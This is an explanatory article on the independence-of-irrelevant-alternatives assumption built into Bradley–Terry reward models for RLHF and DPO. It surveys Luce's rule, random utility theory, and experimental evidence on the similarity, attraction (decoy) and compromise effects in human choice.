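# Decoy, compromise and similarity effects and the independence assumption in Bradley–Terry reward models

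## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model assume about choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly for language models, whose good behaviour is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. People can usually say which of two paragraphs is better, even if they can't give either one a meaningful score. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the system to increase it. The conversion requires a theory of how choices depend on scores, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons.

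In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices among any number of options. With two options, it is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. Luce's rule assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula inherit this assumption. Experiments have since found choices that violate it, including the attraction effect (also called the decoy effect), the compromise effect and the similarity effect. In each, adding an option changes the odds between the existing ones.

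### From annotators' choices to a trained policy

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data by showing an annotator, who may be a person or another language model, a prompt with two responses and having the annotator choose one. The responses shown are the choice set, or menu. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number for each prompt and response. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn more reward.

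Write s(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equivalently, s(A) − s(B) equals the log-odds of A over B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they look for the network parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. If the current scores are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the model gives A a probability of 62 percent. The loss is then 0.47 if the annotator chooses A and 0.97 if the annotator chooses B, and the less probable choice also changes the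 scores more. If 62 annotators in 100 choose A, the likelihood is highest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The absolute level of the scores is arbitrary because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the standard objective for the last step as expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards text on which the reward model is unreliable and collects high scores for degenerate answers. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy times e^(reward/β). If two responses start equally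 likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one become 1.65 to 1 when β is 1, and about 148 to 1 when β is 0.1. When β is small, a small error in a score difference can therefore become a large error in the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, inverts this last formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the starting probability of a response, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy directly on annotators' choices. This removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop but keeps the same model of choice. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*,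 count the step from pairwise preferences to single scores as one of two approximations in standard RLHF, and DPO keeps that one.

### From pairs to longer menus

Luce's rule gives each option a positive strength. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths on the menu. With strength v(A) = e^(s(A)), the rule for a menu M reads

P(A from M) = e^(s(A)) / (sum of e^(s(X)) over every X in M).

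When M contains only A and B, dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists call the general rule the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax function.

The probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide the first by the second, leaving v(A)/v(B) = e^(s(A) − s(B)). The odds of choosing A over B therefore don't depend on the other options on the menu. Adding a third option enlarges the denominator and so reduces the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion.

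Take three responses with scores 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their strengths are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.

| Menu | A (score 1.0) | B (score 0.5) | C (score 0) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 62.2% | 37.8% | – | 1.65 |
| B, C | – | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| A, C | 73.1% | – | 26.9% | – |
| A, B, C | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.65 |

Adding C lowers A's probability of being chosen by almost 12 percentage points and B's by about 7, but the ratio of the two probabilities stays at 1.65. This is a strong prediction, because the formula uses nothing about C except its score. It gives the same ratio whether C is a slightly worse copy of A or a rambling answer that makes B look concise.

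Luce instead started with a condition on choice probabilities. The probability of choosing A from a large menu must equal the probability of choosing A from a smaller menu inside it, times the probability that a choice from the large menu is also in the smaller one. In the table, 0.622 × (0.506 + 0.307) is 0.506, as the condition requires. If every option has some chance of being chosen and the condition holds across all possible menus, then each option can be assigned a strength such that the formula reproduces every choice probability.

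### Fixed scores and independent noise

A second derivation of Luce's rule uses a random utility model, in which each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility at the time. Each utility is a fixed score, s(A) for option A, plus random noise. If the noise terms are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used to model the largest of many random quantities), the choice probabilities follow Luce's rule exactly.

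Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, proves it by reducing every menu to a pair. To be chosen, A has to beat the best of its rivals. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is also a Gumbel variable, centred on the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over those rivals. In the example, B and C together act like one rival with a score of ln(1.65 + 1), or 0.974. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so the contest between A and this combined rival is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. A's score is higher by 0.026, which gives it a 50.6 percent chance of being chosen, as in the table.

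Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe what the model assumes about annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response to a prompt has one fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from drawing annotators from a population, and the Bradley–Terry formula results if the biases are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale.

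This account makes two separate assumptions about an annotator's bias. First, it assumes that the bias depends on the prompt, the response and the annotator, but not on the competing response, so an annotator cannot find an answer wordier because the one beside it is terse. Second, it assumes that the biases for different responses are independent. An annotator who dislikes bulleted lists violates this assumption by marking down every bulleted response, which makes the biases for those responses correlated. IIA can then fail on larger menus even though no annotator's taste depends on the menu.

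The Gumbel shape matters less for pairs than for longer menus. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the result is the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Its curve for two options is close to the logistic one, but the odds between two options do not stay exactly constant as the menu grows. All random utility models share a weaker property called regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one.

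### What the assumption implies when every menu is a pair

Most reward models learn from pairs, and a data set of pairs cannot test IIA in its plain form, because no two different menus contain the same two options. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, call Luce's axiom vacuous in this case. Luce's choice rule still constrains choices between pairs through the product rule, which requires the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C to equal the odds of A over C. The lecture notes *Random Utility Models 2* derive this by multiplying v(A)/v(B) by v(B)/v(C) to get v(A)/v(C).

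Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for any three options, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. In the table these are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe the same condition using probabilities. The probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate comparisons must equal the probability of making the three opposite choices. With the table's values, both probabilities are 10.4 percent.

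Transitivity is a much weaker requirement than additive log-odds. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each time by 62 to 38. The majorities form a consistent ranking, but the log-odds are about 0.5 for every pair, while the model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the sum of the other two, about 1.0. No set of three scores can reproduce these choices. With equally many comparisons of each pair, maximum likelihood spaces the scores about 0.33 apart and predicts 58, 58 and 66 percent. The fitted model gets the order right but all three probabilities wrong, and the misfit can't be detected from the scores alone.

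Choices from a mix of pairs and larger menus can also refute Luce's rule, even when neither Luce's axiom nor the product rule applies. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm consider an experimenter who offers the triple A, B, C and, separately, each of those three options paired with a fourth, D. Luce's axiom does not apply because none of the pairs is contained in the triple, and the product rule does not apply because the pairs form no circle. Under Luce's rule, however, if A does better against D than B does, A must have the greater strength, so B cannot be chosen more often than A from the triple. Their general condition requires the product of choice probabilities to be the same in both directions around every circle of overlapping menus. It is necessary and sufficient for Luce's rule on any collection of menus. If no circle runs through different menus, every pattern of choices fits the rule.

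Reward-model data often have no such circles. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that applies the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' comparisons of language models' answers. It had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with each model in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. If every response had its own free score, such data could never contradict the Bradley–Terry model, and they would not show how responses from different pairs compare.

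The neural network links responses that annotators never compared by computing scores from features of the text. Even a response that no annotator has compared with anything receives a score, because it resembles responses that annotators did compare. Circular preferences can then reappear among kinds of response, even though no single response appears twice. If annotators tend to prefer detailed answers to brief ones, brief ones to hedged ones, and hedged ones to detailed ones, a reward model that scores text by these features cannot match all three preferences. The assumption of one fixed score per response therefore matters most in extrapolation, where annotators' choices cannot test it directly.

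### Arrow's condition of the same name

In voting theory, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has a different meaning. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the phrase for a condition on rules that combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. *Arrow's Theorem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the condition as requiring that the group's comparison of two alternatives depend only on how individuals compare those two. Arrow proved that, outside the simplest cases, no rule can satisfy this condition together with a few other modest requirements.

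The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, violates it. Suppose five annotators rank three responses, with two points for first place and one for second. Three rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If those two annotators then move C to last place, ranking the responses B, A, C, A wins by 8 points to 7, although no annotator has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

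In this example, opinion about a third alternative changed while the menu stayed the same. People often mistake Arrow's condition for a rule about adding or removing a candidate, and Arrow encouraged the confusion with an example that did not fit his definition. Luce's condition does compare menus, and it concerns choice probabilities, which may come from one person choosing on many occasions or from a pool of people. Neither condition implies the other. Both are relevant to reward models because a model fitted to pooled choices is also a rule for combining opinions. Rawat reports work in which such a model behaves much like a Borda count. From here on, "IIA" alone means Luce's condition.

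### How the model reached language models, and how far it has spread

Bradley and Terry's model was used for decades, notably to rank sports teams, before machine learning researchers adopted it. Luce's rule became a standard tool of economics through Daniel McFadden's logit analysis of choice in the 1970s. Rawat traces the modern line of work to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human comparisons without a hand-written reward function. Researchers then applied the method to language models, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the three-stage pipeline in their paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions.

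The Bradley–Terry model is attractive because annotators make only the kind of judgement they make well, reinforcement learning gets the single number it needs, and the loss takes one line of code. The early papers contain little discussion of whether people choose in the way the formula requires, and Sun and colleagues write that the foundational work on RLHF left its assumptions about annotators unstated. Lambert defends the model on practical grounds as a useful approximation that often works well.

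Sun and colleagues give a more principled argument. A reward model used to pick the best of several candidate responses only needs to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. They show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response wins its comparison, can serve the same purpose, and they test both approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs. By this argument, a good deal of misfit is acceptable, including the 58, 58 and 66 percent above. The argument applies less when developers train a policy with the divergence penalty, because the size of each score difference then sets the odds between responses. It also doesn't apply where the other options on the menu have changed which response most annotators prefer, because the correct ranking then depends on the menu.

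The November 2026 edition of Lambert still calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind and attributes most preference tuning to it. In January 2026, Raheja and Pochhi classified seven leading methods by their choice model and put four under Bradley–Terry: the classic pipeline, DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy), and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that accepts reward from any source, so whether it belongs in this group depends on where the reward comes from. Neither work counts training runs, and companies keep much of the relevant practice private.

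Preference tuning has become a smaller part of refining language models. RLHF accounted for much of the interest in early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, but Lambert now describes it as one of several components, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Verifiable rewards do not involve a model of human choice. Bradley–Terry scores matter most where a program cannot check the response, as with style, tone and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.

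## What are the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, and which assumption does each break?

Suppose annotators judge responses on two qualities, brevity and detail, each rated from 0 to 10. Response A scores 8 for brevity and 4 for detail, while response B scores 5 for brevity and 7 for detail. Neither is better on both, so an annotator has to decide how much brevity to give up for more detail. Suppose also that annotators who see only A and B split evenly between them.

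Each of the three context effects comes from adding a third response at a particular place on a graph of brevity against detail. A near-copy of B, which makes the same points in slightly different words, lies almost on top of B. The similarity effect occurs when this copy takes share mainly from B rather than from A. A response with 4 for brevity and 6 for detail is worse than B in both respects but still more detailed than A. This response is a decoy, B is its target, and A is the competitor. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy raises B's share. A response with 2 for brevity and 10 for detail lies further along the line from A through B, which makes B the middle option. The compromise effect occurs when adding this response raises B's share relative to A's.

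These made-up shares show the three patterns.

| Third response | Brevity, detail | A's share | B's share | Third response's share | Log-odds of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| Near-copy of B | 5, 7 | 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.69 |
| Decoy for B | 4, 6 | 38% | 60% | 2% | 0.46 |
| Extreme beyond B | 2, 10 | 25% | 45% | 30% | 0.59 |

All three effects break IIA, under which every entry in the last column would be zero. Luce's rule allows the third response to take any share, but A and B started with equal shares, so they must lose equal amounts. A near-copy as strong as B would leave each of the three responses with a third. The decoy's 2 percent would leave A and B with 49 percent each, and the extreme response's 30 percent would leave them with 35 percent each.

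Only the decoy example in this table breaks regularity, because B's share rises from 50 to 60 percent. In the compromise example, B's share falls to 45 percent, but A's falls further, so B gains only relative to A. A compromise effect can break regularity only if the middle option's own share rises.

### Why no random utility model can produce the attraction effect

In a random utility model, the draw of utilities does not depend on the menu. In any draw that leads an annotator to choose B from A, B and the decoy, B's utility is higher than A's, so the annotator would also choose B from A and B alone. B's probability therefore cannot be greater on the larger menu. The same argument works for any option and any added rival, so every random utility model satisfies regularity (ignoring ties, which have zero probability when the noise is continuous).

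The proof holds for any shape of noise. B's share still cannot rise from 50 to 60 percent if a developer replaces the Gumbel distribution with a normal one, makes the noise larger for some responses, or correlates it across responses. To reproduce the attraction effect, a model needs utilities that change with the menu.

The similarity effect requires only correlated noise, which is plausible for near-copies because an annotator who is in the mood for detail will like both of them. If B and its copy always receive the same noise, apart from a tiny tie-breaker, A beats both in half of the draws, and the tie-breaker divides the other half between B and its copy. This gives the 50, 25 and 25 percent in the table without any change in the scores. A richer noise model can therefore explain the similarity effect but not the attraction effect.

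### Debreu's records and the two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the similarity problem in 1960 in a review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener chooses among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60 percent of the time and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. The strengths are then in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so Luce's rule gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or 43 percent, when all three are available. The rule therefore implies that merely adding a second recording of the same symphony makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

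The usual version today is about commuters who split evenly between driving and taking a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If the two colours count as separate options of equal strength, Luce's rule predicts that the share of commuters who drive falls from a half to a third, although nobody's journey has changed. We would instead expect drivers to keep driving and bus passengers to divide between the colours.

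In the bus example, every pair of options splits 50–50, which is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for equal scores. Data from pairs alone therefore wouldn't reveal the model's error, which appears only when someone uses those scores to predict choices from all three options.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a process of choice that treats similar options differently. Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions* describes it as a way to handle complicated choices by comparing options on one attribute at a time. Each option has a set of aspects, such as "gives an example" or "fits on one screen", and each aspect has a positive value. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its value, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share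 don't affect the choice, because they eliminate nothing.

For two options, only the aspects that one has and the other lacks can decide the matter:

P(A over B) = v(aspects of A that B lacks) / (v(aspects of A that B lacks) + v(aspects of B that A lacks)).

The lecture notes *Heuristic Choice Models* give the rule for three options. Write v(a) for the value of the aspects that only A has, v(ab) for those that A and B share but C lacks, and so on. Let K be the sum of v(a), v(b), v(c), v(ab), v(ac) and v(bc). Then

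P(A from A, B, C) = (v(a) + v(ab) × P(A over B) + v(ac) × P(A over C)) / K.

Each of the three terms in the numerator is one way A can be chosen. If only A has the selected aspect, A is chosen immediately. If A shares the aspect with one other option, the third option is eliminated and the choice is between the remaining two.

Suppose the brief response A has aspects of its own worth 1, while the fuller response B and a near-copy of B share aspects worth 0.9 and each have another 0.1 of their own. As a pair, A and B split evenly, since each has aspects worth 1 that the other lacks. When all three are available, K is 2.1, so A's probability is 1/2.1, or 47.6 percent, and B's is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)/2.1, or 26.2 percent, as is the copy's. The shares approach 50, 25 and 25 percent as the overlap between B and the copy becomes complete. If B and the copy shared no aspects, each of the three would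 receive a third, as under Luce's rule.

The theory also shows that similarity can cause problems in choices between only two options. In the lecture notes' example, a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome are each worth 1,000, and a third option is the same Paris trip with a one-dollar bonus. People split evenly between Paris and Rome. They always choose Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, and the pair formula gives this a probability of 1/(1 + 0), or 1. The bonus hardly matters against Rome, where Paris with the bonus wins with probability 1,001/2,001, barely above a half. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit all three probabilities. If the bonus adds 0.001 to the log-odds against Rome, it must add the same amount against plain Paris, so the model would predict that almost half of travellers refuse the dollar.

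Tversky tested whether similar options take share from each other by having a small group of people choose repeatedly from pairs and triples. The options were dot patterns, college applicants described by intelligence and motivation, and gambles described by odds and payoffs. Luce's constant ratios held fairly well for the dot patterns but failed for the applicants and gambles, where an added option took more share from the option it resembled than from the other. This fits Tversky's theory that people eliminate options by their attributes, because applicants and gambles have separate attributes, whereas judging which pattern has more dots involves only one.

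Elimination by aspects is a random utility model, even though it describes choice as eliminating options rather than maximising utility. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) derives it by attaching independent extreme-value noise (the family that includes the Gumbel distribution) to aspects instead of whole options, so options that share aspects also share noise. The multinomial logit model is a special case. Elimination by aspects explains Debreu's records but cannot explain an attraction effect, because random utility models obey regularity.

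### One changeable person or many fixed ones

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, note that economists who study demand usually interpret a choice probability as the share of a population that prefers one option, whereas psychologists and experimental economists interpret it as the variability of one person's choices. Reward model data generally come from many annotators, which greatly affects what a failure of IIA reveals about them.

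Pooled choices can show a similarity effect even when every annotator's preferences stay fixed. Suppose that 50 of 100 annotators like the brief response A best. Another 25 rank B first, its near-copy second and A last, and the other 25 rank the copy first, B second and A last. The annotators split 50–50 between A and B. When the copy is added, 50 choose A, 25 choose B and 25 choose the copy, so the copy takes choices only from B.

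Pooling annotators' choices can produce the similarity effect even when every annotator follows Luce's rule exactly. Suppose half of the annotators give A a strength of 9 and B and its copy 1 each, while the other half give A a strength of 1 and B and its copy 9 each. When only A and B are offered, each receives half of the choices overall. When the copy is added, A receives 82 percent of the choices in the first group and 5 percent in the second, an average of 43.5 percent, while B averages 28 percent. The ratio of B's share to A's falls from 1 to 0.65 overall, although it stays constant within each group.

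Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, state that if each person always takes the option they value most, a new option can still change the relative shares of the others, because it appeals more to some people than to others. But regularity must still hold in the pooled data. The proof above covers this case if the random draw decides which annotator chooses.

An attraction effect is therefore much stronger evidence about individuals. If the same 100 annotators choose B 50 times without the decoy and 60 times with it, at least ten of them switched from A to B even though A was still available. This can't happen if each annotator has a fixed ranking, even if the rankings differ between annotators.

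The conclusion depends on the same population facing both menus. If general readers see A and B while specialists, 60 percent of whom prefer B anyway, see the menu with the decoy, the figures will look like an attraction effect even if the decoy influenced no one. Researchers can avoid this by assigning people to menus at random, which leaves only sampling error, or by giving the same people both menus. In the second design, people whose choices vary from day to day will sometimes switch by chance, so researchers have to check whether more switches go towards the target than away from it.

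### Regularity fails in a classroom

Before 1982, regularity appeared to hold. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) quotes Luce's 1977 remark that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. For instance, a 1963 experiment on gambles had found choices that violated Luce's ratio rule but not regularity.

The known exceptions to regularity were imaginary, and Huber and colleagues retell two of them. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and does not want one that a neighbour could also buy. If the shop stocks a duplicate of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu becomes willing to order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Both people follow a rule about the set of options. Huber and colleagues wanted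 to know whether regularity could fail without such a rule.

In the experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, with two numbers describing each option. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. One decoy cost $1.80 with a rating of 40, and another cost $2.20 with a rating of 50. The target dominated both decoys because each was worse than it on one attribute and equal on the other. The competitor dominated neither, because both decoys were cheaper than it.

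A decoy that people almost never choose makes a sensitive test of regularity. An attractive new option takes share from all the existing ones, which can hide a boost to one of them. If nobody chooses the new option, any change in the odds between the other two must raise the share of one of them, so any violation of IIA also violates regularity. Students chose the decoys about 2 percent of the time.

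Huber and colleagues compared different groups of students and found that adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share went from 44 to 66 percent. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

The effect was smaller within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students made the same choices without the decoys. The target's share was 53 percent without a decoy and 56 percent with one. Students switched between the target and the competitor in 109 cases. In 69 of these they chose the target when the decoy was present, and in 40 they chose the competitor. A gap this large would be unlikely if switches in either direction were equally probable. When Huber and colleagues also counted students who chose the decoy as moving away from the target, the result was only marginally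 significant. They attribute the weakness of this test to students repeating their earlier answers. That is plausible, but the evidence about individuals, where a violation is most informative, was still thinner than the evidence from groups.

The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute and were worse on its weak one, like the beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40, added 13 points on average. Decoys that matched it on the weak attribute and were worse on the strong one added only 4. The more effective decoys were also closer to the target relative to the competitor, the reverse of what a similarity effect would predict. In the brevity and detail example, a response similar to B takes half of B's votes if it is just as good, but brings B new votes if it is slightly worse. A model that only measures how similar two responses are will get one of these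 cases wrong.

Dominance also creates a version of the free-dollar problem. Huber and colleagues point out that if the target always beats the decoy, the two must be infinitely far apart on a utility scale. The competitor beats the decoy only some of the time, so the distance between them is finite, as is the distance between the competitor and the target. No single scale can fit all three distances. Luce avoided this problem by restricting his theory to menus without dominated options. A reward model has no such restriction because it has to score bad responses as well as good ones.

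Itamar Simonson repeated the test with 372 marketing students in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). A beer that cost $1.90 had a 31 percent share against a better one at $2.80. Its share was 43 percent among students who also saw a decoy meant to favor it, and 19 percent among those who saw a decoy meant to favor the better beer. Choices between two cars showed the same pattern. Later researchers have disputed how far such results extend beyond products described by two numbers.

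### The pull of the middle

Simonson's paper also introduced the compromise effect. Simonson expected that adding a more extreme option to the menu would have two opposing effects on the option next to it. The new option would take some of its share, because the two are close substitutes, but would also make it more appealing by putting it in the middle. Simonson therefore predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to its old rival, whether or not its own share went up.

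The study covered apartments, calculators, calculator batteries, mouthwash and televisions. On average, an option's share was 17.5 points larger when it was in the middle than when it was not, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant. Some of these comparisons changed more than one option at a time, so not all of them test regularity.

The calculators allow a direct check of IIA. Students chose among three models from a longer series in which models with more functions had a higher risk of needing repair. When the 16-function model was in the middle, 48 percent chose it and 47 percent chose the 24-function model. When the set shifted one step toward more functions, putting the 24-function model in the middle, 45 percent chose that model and 26 percent chose the 16-function one. The odds of choosing the 24-function model over the 16-function model rose from about 1:1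 to 1.7:1.

For the batteries, Simonson used a third option that students could see but not choose. When students saw only a 12-hour battery and a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode, 57 percent chose the 12-hour battery. Its share was 66 percent when they also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40 percent when they saw an unavailable 16-hour one. Because nobody could choose the third battery, this design removes substitution and leaves only the effect of position.

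Simonson also estimated the size of the effects in logit units, the same units as a Bradley–Terry score. The fitted model scored each option using the student's own ratings of how much the attributes mattered, then added a bonus if the option dominated another or was in the middle. Among students who expected their choices to stay private, the bonus for dominating was 1.17, which multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 3.2. The bonus for being in the middle was 0.63, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Both are large, since a difference of 0.5 between two options is enough for the higher-scoring one to be chosen 62 percent of the time.

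Simonson and Tversky later found a similar pattern with real cameras from a catalogue. Students split 50–50 between a Minolta at $169.99 and one at $239.99. When a third Minolta at $469.99 was also on offer, the shares were 22, 57 and 21 percent, from cheapest to most expensive. The middle camera's rise from 50 to 57 percent is weak evidence against regularity, because with only about 110 students in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence against IIA, because among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $239.99 one rose from 50 to 72 percent, which is far too large a change to put down to chance.

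Being in the middle does not help an option that is a poor bargain. Simonson and Tversky offered petrol at three octane levels, with the lowest at $1.01 a gallon and the highest at $1.21. When the middle grade was $1.08, it did better against each of the others with all three on offer than in pairs, but at $1.14 it did worse against both. They found the same reversal with computers, although only some of the individual differences were statistically significant. The compromise effect is therefore most likely when the middle option lies on or above the straight line between the extremes, as B does between the brief response and the very long one.

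The effect can also be lopsided. When students chose between two cassette recorders, 51 percent picked a basic model at $39.99 and 49 percent picked a top model at $149.99. When a $64.99 model was added, the basic model's share fell to 9 percent, but the top model's fell only to 43 percent. Simonson and Tversky call this polarization and suggest that people avoid the lowest-quality option more than the most expensive one. An annotator might likewise avoid the least informative of three responses without minding the longest.

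Compromise effects that are consistent with regularity still require strange preferences if each annotator's ranking is fixed. In the table, A's share falls from 50 to 25 percent when the extreme response is added. None of A's supporters can have moved to B, since they prefer A to B, so a quarter of all annotators must rank the longest response first, the shortest second and the middle one last. If nobody ranked the middle response last, everyone who chose the extreme one would come from B, leaving A with 50 percent and B with 20. Simonson and Tversky show that, under conditions they consider very plausible, fixed preferences always make the middle option lose relatively more than the far one, a property they call the betweenness inequality. A random utility model can fit the compromise figures in the table, but only if a large group of annotators prefers both extremes to the middle.

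## How reliably do the effects appear when people choose, and when they judge texts?

The experiments that established the attraction and compromise effects described almost every option with two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Annotators judging chatbot responses don't have such numbers, so they have to read the responses and compare their impressions of how accurate and clear each one is. In 2014 two groups of researchers reported that the attraction effect mostly disappears when people see pictures or read descriptions instead of numbers. Their results started a dispute about how far the effect extends.

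### Numbers, pictures and words

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered people the same gambles with the chances either written as percentages or drawn as the shaded part of a wheel. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of winning $197 and a 28 percent chance of winning $516. Some of them also saw a decoy, a 23 percent chance of winning $507, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the riskier gamble. The decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share of choices from 14 to 28 percent when the chances were written as percentages, but raised it only from 24 to 26 percent when they were drawn as wheels. A second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, gave much the same result.

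They made similar comparisons with frozen orange juice and with televisions, showing 240 people the televisions' picture quality either as a rating out of ten or as a photograph. They also tested restaurants described only in words. The last column of the table shows the change in the log-odds of the target over the competitor, which would be zero under IIA.

| Options | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Change in log-odds |
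|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | Percentages | 14% | 28% | +0.9 |
| Gambles, large prizes | Wheels | 24% | 26% | +0.1 |
| Gambles, small prizes | Percentages | 21% | 37% | +0.8 |
| Gambles, small prizes | Wheels | 34% | 35% | 0.0 |
| Televisions | Quality ratings | 33% | 57% | +1.0 |
| Televisions | Photographs | 53% | 35% | −0.7 |
| Orange juice | Quality ratings | 26% | 56% | +1.3 |
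| Orange juice | Ratings and descriptions | 14% | 26% | +0.8 |
| Orange juice | Descriptions only | 26% | 22% | −0.1 |
| Restaurants | Descriptions only | 47% | 49% | +0.1 |

When the options were described only by numbers, the decoys multiplied the odds of choosing the target by between 2.2 and 3.7. Simonson's 1989 estimate is in the same range: dominating another option added 1.17 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. When at least one attribute was not given as a number, the decoys changed the odds little, except for a marginally significant drop for the televisions.

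The restaurant and orange juice experiments are the most like judging text. The target restaurant had superb food but inattentive waiters and dirty tablecloths, while its competitor had flawless service and mediocre food. The decoy had worse food than the target and even worse service. In an experiment published in 1998, a decoy of this kind apparently raised the target's share from 38 to 61 percent, but the analysis left out 18 people who chose the decoy. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the test with 199 people, only 4 percent chose the decoy and the target's share barely changed. With about 100 people in each group, that result is compatible with a gain of 9 percentage points, the average Huber and colleagues found in 1982.

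The orange juice experiment is more informative because it had 517 participants. Half of them also converted each description into a score out of 100 before choosing. The target's share fell slightly in both halves, from 26 to 22 percent and from 21 to 19 percent, which makes a true gain of 9 points unlikely.

Frederick and colleagues ran another 19 experiments on fruit, hotel rooms, jelly beans, films and other familiar things, with between 68 and 681 people in each. None produced a significant attraction effect, and the only significant result was in the opposite direction. The share of people choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70 to 52 percent when the options also included a bottle labelled Duck Fart Spring Water. The researchers call this a repulsion effect and suggest that an option's bad qualities can make others of the same kind less appealing.

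These tests measured whether the target's share rose, so they could have missed a violation of IIA that didn't violate regularity. But the effect is still absent when we calculate each share among only the people who chose one of the two original options. On that measure, the target gains in 7 of the 19 experiments and loses in 12, with an average loss of about 3 points.

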